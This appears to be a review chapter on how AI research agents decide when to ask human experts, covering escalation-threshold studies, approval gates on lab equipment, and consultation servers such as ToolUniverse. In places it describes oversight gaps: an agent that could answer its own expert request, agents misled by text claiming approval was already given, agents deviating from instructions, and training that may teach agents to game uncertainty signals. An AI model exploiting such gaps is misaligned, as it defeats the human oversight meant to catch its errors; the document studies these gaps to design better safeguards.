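An agent can accurately estimate its chances of being right and still ask for help at the wrong times. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied the estimate and the threshold for asking separately. They gave eight models from four families cases with a recorded human decision: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each case came with an accuracy signal, a sentence on how well a simple statistical rule predicted such cases, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had their loans approved. The model predicted the decision, then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate.

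All eight models escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose, but they differed widely in how much accuracy they required. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so on the fitted line they would escalate more than half the time even when the prediction was certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more cautious, since the larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one but the larger GPT model had a lower one. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking a question, the threshold should be 75%, and the closest model was six points away.

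The researchers then removed the accuracy signal to estimate how accurate the models believed they were. If a model now escalated as often as it had when the signal was 85%, they inferred that it believed its accuracy was 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of Wikipedia comment. Because the method infers belief from behaviour, a model that training had made cautious about loans would look underconfident even if it judged its accuracy correctly.

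DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to move the models towards the correct threshold. They told the models that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, let them reason more, or did both. The table shows how often each model made the better choice under that weighting.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
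| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only when it was given the costs and allowed to reason about them. Reasoning without the costs made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less. This suggests that anyone setting up an AI scientist could take the easy first step of stating the costs in the prompt and letting the model reason about them.

Fine-tuning did better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. It made the right choice essentially 100% of the time, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data. When they removed the signal, its score fell to about 84%, because it had learned to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but with a made-up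 accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

None of these tasks was scientific. Each was a yes-or-no question with thousands of past cases from which to calculate an accuracy signal. A laboratory might do something similar for routine decisions by logging how often the agent's choices turned out well, but not for a one-off choice such as which kidney compound to make.

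### Disagreement between runs and between models

A designer can run a model several times on the same task and count the different answers or sequences of actions it produces, instead of asking it how sure it is. The agent asks an expert if the count is too high. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs of four models, 82% to 87% of answers were correct on tasks where the runs produced at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 41% to 65% where they produced four or more.

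Part of this gap exists because hard tasks produce both more variation and more mistakes. Among easy tasks alone, the gap shrank to 7–17 points for three of the models and vanished for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A signal that picks out hard tasks is still useful for deciding when to ask, but a measure of difficulty that takes less compute might work nearly as well as running the agent many times.

When an agent's runs disagree, that is a better reason to ask an expert than to let the runs vote on the answer. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports a result by Mehta that voting adds only 0 to 2 percentage points in multi-step agents, because an agent commits to early errors and carries them forward.

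This signal fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work in which detectors based on consistency did worse than chance on such errors. Using models from several companies only partly helps, because they share some confident errors. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, before each attempt, the three models agreed on whether it would succeed for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When told to look for problems, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

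In the compound example, ten runs might all choose compound A because they relied on the same whole-kidney dataset. The designer could make the runs more independent by giving each a different dataset. The conflict over the tubule cells would then show up as disagreement between the runs, and the agent could take it to the biologist.

### Repeated failure

A count of failures is based on the results of the agent's actions, so the model doesn't have to judge itself. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) uses such a count in AHCE, a framework tested on agents playing the video game Minecraft. The agent splits a goal, such as making a stone pickaxe, into sub-tasks. A sub-task fails if it takes more than a set number of steps. After each failure, the agent tries to correct its plan. It asks a person for help when the number of consecutive failures exceeds a limit, n_max. The main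 experiments set n_max to 3, so the agent asks after the fourth failure in a row.

A separate language model then talks to the expert. It writes out its reasoning, asks a question, adds the reply to its context and continues, asking more questions if necessary, until it has a complete plan. Wang and colleagues trained this model by reinforcement learning, which compared several attempts at each problem and favoured those that scored above the group's average. The problems came from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several linked facts. The model therefore learned to gather missing information from an outside source, but nothing about Minecraft. Its plan either goes into the instructions for the agent's planner or triggers a ready-made manoeuvre, such as walking out of a desert.

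Ten people with Minecraft experience served as the experts, each in one trial of all 15 tasks. The table compares an agent that never asks, a version that shows the expert the agent's action log, and the full system with its larger questioning model (32 billion parameters).

| System | Success, medium tasks | Success, hard tasks | Expert's time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 64% | 10% | 0 s |
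| Shows the log | 86% | 68% | 310 s |
| Full AHCE | 96% | 82% | 79 s |

On easy tasks, every version succeeded every time. On hard tasks, most of the improvement came from asking for help in any form, since even sending the expert the raw log raised success by 58 percentage points. The trained questioner added another 14 points and cut the expert's time by about three quarters.

Wang and colleagues also varied the limit n_max on two tasks. On the stone pickaxe, raising it from 1 to 3 cut the share of total time involving a person from nearly 30% to 10%. Above 3, success fell sharply because the agent got into situations it could not recover from by itself. Running time also became much less predictable, because some runs succeeded by luck and others got stuck in long, fruitless loops. However high the limit, the expert's time on the pickaxe never fell below about 50 to 60 seconds, because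 the agent lacked some knowledge it could not discover by retrying. On the simpler task of making a wooden sword, success stayed at 100% up to a limit of 5.

The right number of failures before asking depends on the task, and two game tasks are weak evidence for what it should be in research. A failed attempt in Minecraft takes only a few minutes. An agent debugging analysis code could reasonably fail three times before asking, but it should not order four failed syntheses first.

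A failure counter also misses mistakes that don't look like failures, such as ordering compound A and getting a good result on purified protein. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an automated research system compared eight ways of testing a statistical model on a small dataset, and all eight gave the same result, zero bias. A built-in checker warned that the conditions were identical, which would have been a good reason to ask an expert. But the run was fully automatic, so the system carried on and produced a paper that could not answer its research question.

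### A threshold learned from past overrides

AutoResearchClaw also includes a mechanism called SmartPause. The system estimates its uncertainty at each of the 23 stages of a project and pauses for a decision when the estimate exceeds a threshold learned from the researcher's past responses. Stages where the researcher often overrides the system get more pauses, while stages with consistently high approval run without them. For example, if a biologist keeps rejecting the agent's choice of assay, the system should pause for that decision more often.

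The approach is attractive because it measures results in the laboratory's own work and doesn't depend on the model's self-assessment, but the evidence for it is thin. Liu and colleagues give no formula for the uncertainty estimate or for how the threshold changes, and they do not test SmartPause separately. Their comparison of intervention modes used scripted responses instead of live researchers, so it could not show how the mechanism learns from real approvals.

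Real approvals may be poor examples for an agent to learn from. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. Some participants had stopped reviewing what their agents did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' access to files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompting them, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to their files.

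Suppose a fifth of an agent's experiment designs are faulty. A careful reviewer who catches nine faults in ten will override 18% of the designs, while a tired one who catches one in ten will override 2%. A system that learns from overrides would rate the second reviewer's agent as much better at designing experiments and pause less often. It would then collect even fewer corrections from that reviewer. Saketos and colleagues' system risked a similar problem when a few lucky results made it stop asking. The problem is worse here, because asking more often would not help if the reviewer approves everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise treats rising acceptance of increasingly complex output as a possible sign that reviewers are becoming more acquiescent rather than that the agent is improving.

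Even careful overrides can mislead an agent about when to pause, because they show how often a researcher disagrees but not how much it matters. If a researcher always rewrote the agent's figure captions, the agent would pause often at that harmless stage. It would seldom pause at a stage where it rarely errs, even if one error there could ruin the project.

An agent can therefore learn reliably from approval history only if somebody checks the approvals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists suitable evidence: how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted among the real ones. The system blocks any planted action before it takes effect. A version of SmartPause could give less weight to approvals from reviewers who miss the planted errors. It could also keep pausing at random at stages with high approval,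 and learn from the results of experiments as well as the researcher's decisions. Until someone tests such a version, it would be safer to use approval history only to add pauses, not to remove them.

### Training agents to ask

Designers can also train the model itself to ask at the right time. Lin and colleagues review several methods, including R-tuning, which trains a model to add "sure" to its answers to training questions it already gets right and "unsure" to its answers to the rest. Another method rewards an agent for stopping on runs that would have failed and penalizes it for stopping on runs that would have succeeded. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), training a model by reinforcement learning on Ask-F1, a score for the quality of an agent's questions, improved how well it asked on database and software tasks.

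*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot to estimate how well it will do if it continues alone and how well it will do with a person's help, given that person's expertise. These estimates provide both sides of the comparison in the decision rule, whereas a confidence score provides only the agent's side.

Lin and colleagues warn that training may teach an agent to manipulate its uncertainty signal without making fewer mistakes, and that fine-tuning on human preferences can make calibration worse. They also found hardly any research on whether good calibration carries over when developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

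The biggest obstacle to training scientific agents to know when to ask may be a shortage of examples. Software comes with automatic tests, so a training program can cheaply check whether an agent should have asked. The 405 questions in SciPredict cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert work, or about 18 hours per question, even though other scientists had already run the experiments.

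## Research steps that always need approval

Some steps need a person's approval even when the agent is almost certain it is right. These are steps that could cause irreversible harm, steps where nobody can check whether the agent's confidence is justified, and steps where a person must be legally or ethically accountable for the decision.

Some research mistakes cannot be undone, such as letting a pathogen escape or ruining a patient's last biopsy sample. An agent's confidence is also hardest to check where mistakes would do the most harm, because calibration requires a record of similar decisions and their outcomes, and laboratories try to prevent the accidents that would provide one. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, point out that an AI scientist could follow every step of a synthesis correctly and still produce a toxic gas. They suggest requiring an expert's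 validation for any action supported by too little data.

The third reason is accountability. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, argue that nobody can hold a machine accountable, but that people who lacked the training or ability to check its work are not fully responsible either. They call this a responsibility gap and suggest that research teams name an "AI guarantor" who answers for the agent's contributions. An approval does little to close the gap if the approver could not have spotted the problem.

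| Step | Example | Why confidence is not enough | Usual approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous chemistry or biology | Growing a pathogen | Nobody can undo an injury or a release | Safety officer or biosafety committee |
| Running an instrument | Raising the power sent to an ion trap | A wrong setting can destroy the equipment | Whoever is in charge of the instrument |
| Spending money or scarce samples | Using up a patient's last biopsy sample | Nobody can replace the sample | Project leader or budget holder |
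| Work with people, animals or patient data | Recruiting volunteers for an experiment | Participants have rights, and the law may require a review | Ethics or animal-care committee, or the data's custodian |
| Publishing a claim | Submitting a paper | Readers may act on an error before anyone corrects it | The authors |

Some steps should be prohibited rather than sent for approval. *LabGuard* (2026) describes software that turns written laboratory rules into automatic checks on an agent's actions. One check blocks any transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (bleach), which releases chlorine gas. An ordinary laboratory has no reason to send that request to a person, who might approve it by mistake.

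### How ethics and biosafety committees approve research

Universities and hospitals already require approval for much of this work, based on the kind of work and not on the researcher's confidence. A surgeon with an excellent record still needs an ethics committee's approval before starting a clinical trial. Biosafety committees review work with dangerous organisms before it begins.

These committees usually approve a protocol that sets limits on the work, and leave the steps within those limits to the researchers. If an agent wants ten more mice than the protocol allows, the researchers must ask for an amendment, even if the agent has good statistical reasons. Permission to use patients' records for one study may not cover a second.

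An ethics committee can approve a kind of study involving human participants and let an automated system run particular experiments of that kind. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system that worked this way under a Princeton University ethics protocol. In each cycle, it published two online experiments, one favoured by each of two rival theories, and collected the responses. The participants were adults who consented on screen before a low-risk task lasting about six to eight minutes.

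*Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes autonomous studies that an Australian ethics committee had approved, with agents limited to the tools that the approval covered. For the first study, the researchers still checked all the settings and launched recruitment of 288 people by hand, though the system did not technically need this. The extra check makes sense because a committee that approves a protocol does not see every setting that the agent will choose.

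Tang and colleagues want similar oversight for autonomous research in general. They propose that committees with expertise in AI safety assess the risks, so that institutions don't have to rely on researchers to disclose them. They also suggest possibly having an expert committee approve each query to a tool that could cause harm. Committees would struggle to do this for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one project, and Tang and colleagues concede that more thorough checks slow the work. It is more practical for people to approve limits in advance and for software to enforce them.

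### Approval before equipment runs

*StarWhisper Telescope* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent system for a Chinese supernova survey in which an astronomer reviews each night's plan before observing starts. The system draws up an observation list for each of ten amateur telescopes in less than a minute per telescope, compared with at least an hour for a doctoral student. The astronomer can change the lists before the system loads them into the telescope software, starts observing when twilight ends and stops at dawn. The smaller telescopes can cover more than 500 patches of sky on a clear night, so approving each movement would be impractical.

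The system needs no approval to stop. At the main observatory, a weather station can halt observations automatically. This is sensible because a needless pause wastes only some observing time, while rain could ruin a telescope. But people have to open and close the domes by hand, so halting observations doesn't protect the telescopes from rain. At the remote sites, the domes stand on villagers' rooftops, and the survey relies on the villagers to close them. The researchers also disabled the start and stop commands during their test of 7,620 queries to avoid damaging anything, so the test provides no evidence about whether these commands, which most need to work, are reliable.

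*Towards an AI Fluid Scientist* (Feng, Ye and Fan, 2025) describes a system that studies how cylinders vibrate in flowing water. In its automatic mode, the system proposes five hypotheses and a researcher picks one, after which no step needs human approval. Agents then plan experiments, run them in a computer-controlled water tunnel and analyse the results, repeating the cycle until another agent judges that the evidence supports or refutes the hypothesis. The system also writes the manuscript.

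This is defensible for the experiments themselves, because the tunnel is one metre long, the water moves at no more than 0.35 metres per second, and a badly designed run wastes little except time. Expert review did not prevent such waste in the system's other mode, where people judge the plans and results. The first 20 or so experiments on a moving upstream cylinder included no baseline with that cylinder at rest. The agent noticed the omission and added the baseline in the next round.

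The same arrangement would be reckless with a chemical reactor, because a researcher who picks a hypothesis has not approved the reagents. Even though the tunnel is safe, a person still needs to read the manuscript before it is published.

### Approval of data and claims

NORA, a research agent for geographic data, has nine checkpoints, from the first interview with the user to the final submission (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, *NORA*, 2026). It needs permission for downloads that are very large or require a login or access key. It also needs approval before it replaces missing data with synthetic data, turns its findings into a paper, or submits that paper.

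The answers to these requests can change the research. In a study of flood risk in a New Jersey beach town, NORA asked for a key to an outside elevation dataset. The researcher refused and told it to use the elevations already stored with its street photographs.

NORA also stops when its work fails an internal review, though a researcher can let it continue. Zhou and colleagues explain that after a failure, such as a missing dataset, a language model may find other data, change the method or reframe the research question. Any of these can alter what the study means, so a person should decide whether the change is valid. In a study of crime prediction in Atlanta, NORA could not access the police data and reported the problem instead of making up a substitute. The researcher then supplied an official file.

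The checkpoints missed a serious error in the flood study. NORA took its list of buildings from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map that lacked many of the town's buildings, so it missed about 80 street panoramas it could have used. The download had worked, so no failure triggered a stop. An expert who knew the map's weaknesses might have caught the problem, but only if asked about the choice of map.

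*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) places eight approval gates between an idea and a finished manuscript. The manuscript's owner approves the scope, literature, method, evidence, claims, responses to AI reviewers, each section and the final release. Each gate has conditions that block approval. For example, a claim can't be approved if it rests on a fabricated result or an unsupported comparison, or if it includes an unmarked inference. AI reviewers can recommend changes, but only the owner can approve a claim.

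Scores for NORA's reports support that last rule. Three language models gave them an average of 7.7 out of 10, while six human experts gave them 6.0. The two groups differed most on rigour and writing, and agreed closely on code quality. If high scores from AI reviewers were enough to release a paper, more papers with weak reasoning would probably be released.

Jha and colleagues tested the part of Paper Pilot that controls citations. Without its rules, two commercial models fabricated up to 25% of their citations when under pressure to cover a topic fully. With the rules, they fabricated none and marked where evidence was missing. This is good evidence for the written rules, but the test did not measure what human approval adds.

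### Instructing an agent to ask and making it wait

Paper Pilot currently relies on prompts, record-keeping and the owner's review. The prompts instruct the model to wait for approval, but no software stops it from drafting the next section. That may be enough for a manuscript, because the model produces only text and the owner still has to submit it, but not for an agent that can act on the world directly.

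Suppose the agent in the compound example has the password to the laboratory's account with a chemical supplier. The laboratory might instruct it to ask the budget holder before placing an order. With an enforced gate, the agent would not have the password. It could only draft the order, and a separate program would place it once the budget holder approved.

Instructing an agent to ask for approval works only if the agent recognises which steps need it, still follows the instruction late in a long run, and isn't misled by what it reads, such as a web page saying that approval has already been given. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025) found that agents running an atomic force microscope could deviate from their instructions, and that small changes to a prompt could greatly alter their performance. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o,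 which are now old. Newer models may well follow instructions more reliably, but even rare failures matter when one unapproved step could destroy an instrument.

An enforced gate works even if the agent doesn't cooperate, as long as its designers have closed every other route to the action and the software correctly identifies which actions to hold back.

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, built such a gate at the University of Toronto. Their agent looked for the best oxidant for making a dye by choosing which samples to run through an instrument that separates mixtures and identifies their molecules by mass. Before the agent could start a campaign of measurements, a researcher had to approve limits on the method, the samples and the number and volume of injections, and switch on the agent's permission to act. The agent could then work within those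 limits without further approval, and once went almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

The agent once tried to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on this permission. The software blocked the request, and the agent posted it in the project's shared chat room for the researcher to review. In all, the software blocked or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, but only this one for missing permission. Most of the others were duplicate requests or scheduling conflicts.

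A human decision led to the approval process being bypassed. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly into the database. Nothing went wrong, but a dangerous change could have been made the same way. Approval systems need a quick, official way to change limits, because busy people will otherwise work around them.

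The limits also affect how the agent does its research. In simulated campaigns on the same data, the agent typically reached the best sample at about its seventh injection. In the one campaign where it had enough injections for all 28 samples, it worked through them in order and reached the best one at its 21st injection. Whoever approves the limits should therefore consider the scientific aim as well as the cost.

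*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter gate at Duke University, where an agent writes the code that controls a trapped-ion experiment. No command reaches the hardware without a digital token that matches its exact contents. For most scripts, software issues the token automatically after two checks. It first screens the script for forbidden commands, then runs it in a simulation and compares every operation with limits for each device. The software blocks any script that exceeds a limit. If a script uses a device without set limits, the software blocks it and refers it to a person.

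Only a person can issue tokens for sensitive operations, mainly those that could permanently damage the hardware. The team gives the agent no access to the most hazardous equipment. The software rejects any script that operates the oxygen supply's gas valve or high-voltage line, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms to the trap.

Matching the token to the exact command prevents an agent from getting approval for one action and then performing another. A laboratory could do the same with purchases. If the budget holder approves five milligrams of compound A and the agent changes the order to fifty, the approval should no longer be valid.

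The Duke gate has gaps too. When an operator tightens a device's limits, scripts that passed under the old limits can still run until the operator cancels their approvals. The simulation follows only one possible outcome of each measurement, so it cannot clear a script whose later steps depend on what the instrument detects. The team also kept a separate way to bypass the gate during the initial deployment.

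Neither system checks everything that a human approver might. The Duke software protects the hardware but does not judge whether an experiment makes sense, and the Toronto software does not assess chemical hazards. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes a 2026 design that uses a simulation to reject hazardous combinations of reagents, excessive volumes, and movements that could cause a collision. People review reconstructions of the runs afterwards.

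Checking that a request is complete is weaker still. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a system in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a cloud laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The system cut the cost of making a protein without living cells by 40%. Software checked that each design was properly specified, but a design can pass that check and still describe an experiment that nobody should run.

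### Hazards that are not on the list

Fixed lists include only the hazards that somebody thought of. Similarly, Hosseini and colleagues argue that guardrails built into agents may fail when an ethical problem is new. A list can also miss a danger that is spread over several steps. Tang and colleagues describe how a malicious user could have an agent make individually harmless components that together produce something dangerous. In that case, each order might pass without needing approval.

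Fixed lists also delay harmless work. If every chemical order needs a signature, the agent has to wait for approval even to order table salt.

Laboratories can deal with unforeseen hazards by listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not. The Duke software does this for devices by blocking any that lack set limits. This adds unnecessary stops, because a new device is usually harmless. Approving a whole campaign at once, as in Toronto, reduces the number of stops. So does starting an agent on well-understood, low-risk tasks and giving it more freedom as it meets safety targets, as Tang and colleagues recommend.

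The agent can cover some of what the list misses by asking for approval on its own initiative. Organa, the robotic chemistry assistant, flags ambiguous instructions and unexpected results for researchers to review, according to Hosseini and colleagues. In the compound example, the agent might notice that an intermediate in the synthesis becomes explosive when dry, even though no rule mentions that substance. It should then be able to stop and ask. But it should not be able to skip a required approval because it considers a step safe, since the fixed list would then again depend on the agent's own confidence.

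This combination still fails when neither the designers nor the agent recognises a hazard, so a laboratory should also limit how much damage an approved step can do. For example, it could have the agent try a new reaction with a few milligrams before anyone approves a larger batch.

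## How a consultation server carries a request to an expert and back

A consultation server is a program that accepts an agent's question, holds it until an expert replies, and returns the reply to the right run. The wait may last hours because the expert may be away from a screen. ToolUniverse's *Human Expert Feedback System* describes one such server from Marinka Zitnik's laboratory at Harvard, which built the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools. The agent reaches the expert by calling a tool in that collection, much as it would query a database. The call travels over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents find and call tools on a server.

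### From the agent to the biologist and back

In the compound example, the agent needs to ask a kidney biologist whether tubule cells make compound A's target, so it calls the consult_human_expert tool. ToolUniverse's *Expert Feedback Tools* lists five fields for this call, which the agent might fill in as follows.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| question | Do kidney tubule cells make this protein, given that two datasets disagree? |
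| specialty | nephrology |
| priority | high |
| context | Where the two datasets come from, and which order depends on the answer |
| timeout_minutes | 5 (the default) |

Only the question is required, although another version of the page on ToolUniverse's site marks all five fields as required. If an agent sends only the question, the biologist has to guess which datasets it refers to, so a laboratory that sets up its own server would do better to require the context too.

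The system runs two servers. Agents connect to port 9876, and the experts' web interface connects to port 9877 (a port is a numbered entry point for connections to a computer). Both servers work on the same stored requests, so nobody has to copy a question from one to the other. The request goes through four steps:

1. The server at port 9876 adds the question to the pending requests under a request ID.
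2. The biologist's dashboard, a web page that refreshes every 15 seconds, displays the question.
3. The biologist types a reply, and the system files it under the same ID. The operation for this is submit_expert_response.
4. The agent receives the reply as the result of its original call. If it has stopped waiting, it can call get_expert_response with the request ID to check for a reply.

The refresh takes at most 15 seconds of the five minutes, so a biologist watching the dashboard has at least four and three-quarter minutes to read the question, look at the data and write an answer. That may be enough for a quick factual question, but it is very little time for a question about two conflicting datasets, and a biologist working at the bench will probably miss the request. An agent can call another tool, get_expert_status, to check whether experts are available and how many requests are pending.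 If no expert is available, it could set a longer time limit before it asks.

The documentation does not specify what the agent receives when the five minutes run out. The separate tool for fetching replies suggests that a late answer stays available, but a laboratory should test this before relying on it.

### Ways of waiting

The consult_human_expert call is blocking, so the agent does nothing else until the reply arrives or the time runs out. The consultation function in SPADE_LLM, a framework for building agents that communicate by chat messages, works the same way. It also waits up to 300 seconds by default, then raises a timeout error.

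Blocking is simple, but every program between the agent and the expert may have its own time limit, and the shortest one ends the wait. When ToolUniverse's developers tested the expert system through their online platform in August 2026, they set a limit of 120 seconds, so the platform would stop waiting three minutes before the expert tool's default limit. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, may stop waiting after only 30 seconds, according to a reply on its behalf in the forum thread *Cursor not handling long-running MCP tool responses*.

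Automatic retries can make this worse. An example configuration in ToolUniverse's guide to adding MCP tools sets a 120-second limit and three retries, five seconds apart. If the server treats each attempt as a new request, the biologist will see the same question several times and may answer a copy that the agent has already abandoned. The usual remedy is for the client (the program through which the agent calls the server) to attach the same identifier to every attempt, so that the server can recognise repeats.

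An agent can avoid the long wait by polling, which means it sends the question, receives an ID at once and checks back later. A developer in *Handling Timeouts with Long-Running MCP Connectors (Vertex AI Agent)* describes this pattern for slow computing jobs. The server returns an ID and starts the job, and a second tool reads a status file that the job keeps updating. A small program on the page did the checking in ChatGPT, while an agent did it on the command line. The small program is better for consulting human experts because each check by an agent uses a language model turn. If an agent checked every 15 seconds, a reply that took a day would use 5,760 turns.

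If an answer may take days, it makes more sense to save the run's state and shut the agent down. Agent frameworks have functions for this, such as `interrupt` in the widely used LangGraph, which saves the state and pauses the run. When the reply arrives, the program loads the saved state and passes the reply to the agent. LangGraph then reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, so any action that came before the question happens twice. For example, if the step reserves an assay slot and then consults the biologist, it will reserve two slots. The designer can prevent this by putting the question first or by recording which actions the agent has already taken.

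Saved state also goes out of date. A week later, somebody may have corrected one of the datasets or given the assay slot to another project, so the agent should check for such changes before it acts on the reply.

### When nobody answers

However the agent waits, someone has to decide beforehand what it should do if no reply comes. ToolUniverse's request has a field for the time limit but none for what the agent should do when time runs out, so that instruction has to go into the agent's prompt or the workflow around it.

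| Fallback | In the compound example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Leave the order unsent until the biologist replies | The assay slot stands empty |
| Continue with reversible work | Analyse a third dataset and draft both orders | The answer makes some of the work useless |
| Go to another expert | Send the question to a second kidney biologist | The substitute knows less or lacks authority |
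| Proceed on a recorded assumption | Order compound A and note that the tissue question is open | Later steps treat the assumption as a fact |

An agent that needs approval for a step has to hold at least that step until the approval arrives. If the budget holder doesn't reply, the agent doesn't have permission to spend the money. A system that approves orders automatically after an hour lets them through unreviewed whenever the budget holder is away for longer than that. The agent can still ask a deputy if the laboratory has authorized that person to approve.

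Consultation gives the agent more freedom, because the agent makes the decision anyway. With the earlier figures, a biologist who is right 97% of the time would cut the expected cost of a mistake from $4,000 to $1,200, so the agent should wait for the reply unless the remaining wait would cost more than $2,800. It isn't worth asking a substitute who is no more reliable than the agent.

Reversible work is usually the best use of the time spent waiting, and it can even make the expert's answer unnecessary, as a positive result from the third dataset would. But the agent should limit this work, or it may spend days preparing for an experiment that the biologist would rule out in one sentence.

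If the agent proceeds on an assumption, it should record the assumption, which steps depend on it and what would show it to be wrong. It should also check for a late reply before each expensive step. If the biologist answers "no" after the synthesis but before the assay, the laboratory has already paid for the compound but can still avoid wasting the assay slot.

It is harder for the agent to proceed on an assumption when it has escalated a decision, especially if the project leader has not yet formed a preference. The agent should leave the choice between the two compounds open and do the work that both need.

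### Who may answer

ToolUniverse's specialty field is a text label, such as cardiology or oncology. The tool that lists pending requests takes no parameters and returns them all, so nothing in the documented design stops a cardiologist from seeing a kidney question. This is fine for a laboratory with three experts who know one another's fields, but it would be a problem for a hospital.

SPADE_LLM leaves the agent to choose which expert to ask. The developer creates a tool for each expert, with a description of what that person knows, and instructs the model to pick the right one. This works only if the descriptions are accurate and the model interprets the question correctly. Otherwise, a question about conflicting protein datasets might go to a statistician, who could offer an explanation without knowing anything about the antibody that caused the conflict.

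Commercial services have their own experts. Pearl's *API Docs Reference* lists one tool that sends a request straight to a human expert and another in which an AI first asks questions for context. Toloka advertises a network of over 10,000 verified experts in more than 20 specialties. A laboratory might find a kidney biologist at short notice through a network like this, but that person would know nothing about the laboratory's unpublished results. The laboratory would also have to send its data to another company.

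Even with good routing, the agent needs a way to identify who replied. ToolUniverse's submit_expert_response has two fields, the request ID and the text of the reply, and neither identifies the expert. A laboratory would have to get the expert's name from a login and check that the expert is allowed to answer that kind of request.

A more serious weakness is that an agent could answer its own question. The tools for asking and answering are on one server, and the August 2026 check found all five at port 9876, where the agents connect. ToolUniverse also has a loader that registers every tool it finds on the expert server, so an agent set up this way could list the pending requests, find its own and submit a response. It might do this without any intent to deceive, because it is trying to finish a task and nobody has replied.

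The remedy is to give agents and experts separate permissions. An agent's credentials should let it submit requests, check their status and fetch its own replies. Listing other people's requests and submitting answers should require an expert's personal login. Marcus' *MCP Tools Reference* describes a server for coding agents that restricts tools by role in roughly this way. Its agents can report a blocker, for instance, but cannot use the tools for human operators. Clients with the human role can use both sets.

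ToolUniverse requires an access token when the server accepts connections from other computers. A single shared token blocks outsiders but does not distinguish the biologist from the agent. Without a token, the server should accept connections only from its own computer, but this does not protect against an agent running on that computer. The example server in ToolUniverse's *Remote Tools Tutorial* accepts connections on every network address and shows no token, so anyone who copies it should add access control first.

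### Free text and structured replies

In ToolUniverse, the expert replies in free text. This suits consultation, because the biologist can reject the question's terms ("neither dataset is any good, stain some tissue first") or add a warning that a form would have no field for. *Democratizing AI scientists using ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the tool as a way to request suggestions or approval, but free text does not suit approval. A budget holder who writes "fine, if the supplier can match last year's price" has neither approved nor refused the order, so a language model would have to interpret the reply, and the approval gate would be only as reliable as that interpretation.

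MCP has a feature for structured replies called elicitation. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), lets a server request information from the user during a tool call. In form mode, the server sends a message and a description of the fields it needs, and the client turns these into a form. The fields can hold text, numbers, a yes or no, or choices from a list, but not nested structures, which the specification excludes to keep the forms simple. For compound A, a purchasing server could send the budget holder a form with a yes-or-no field for the order and a number field for the maximum price.

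The client returns one of three actions. "Accept" means the person submitted the form, "decline" means they explicitly refused, and "cancel" means they closed it without choosing. The specification suggests offering alternatives after a refusal and trying again later after a cancellation. This distinction is useful for the fallbacks above because only a cancelled form resembles an unanswered question.

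The action "accept" means that the person submitted the form, which a careless developer could mistake for approval. If the budget holder sets the approval field to "no" and submits the form, the action is still "accept", so the server has to read the field itself. The developer should also avoid giving that field a default of "yes", since clients are supposed to fill in default values before the person sees the form.

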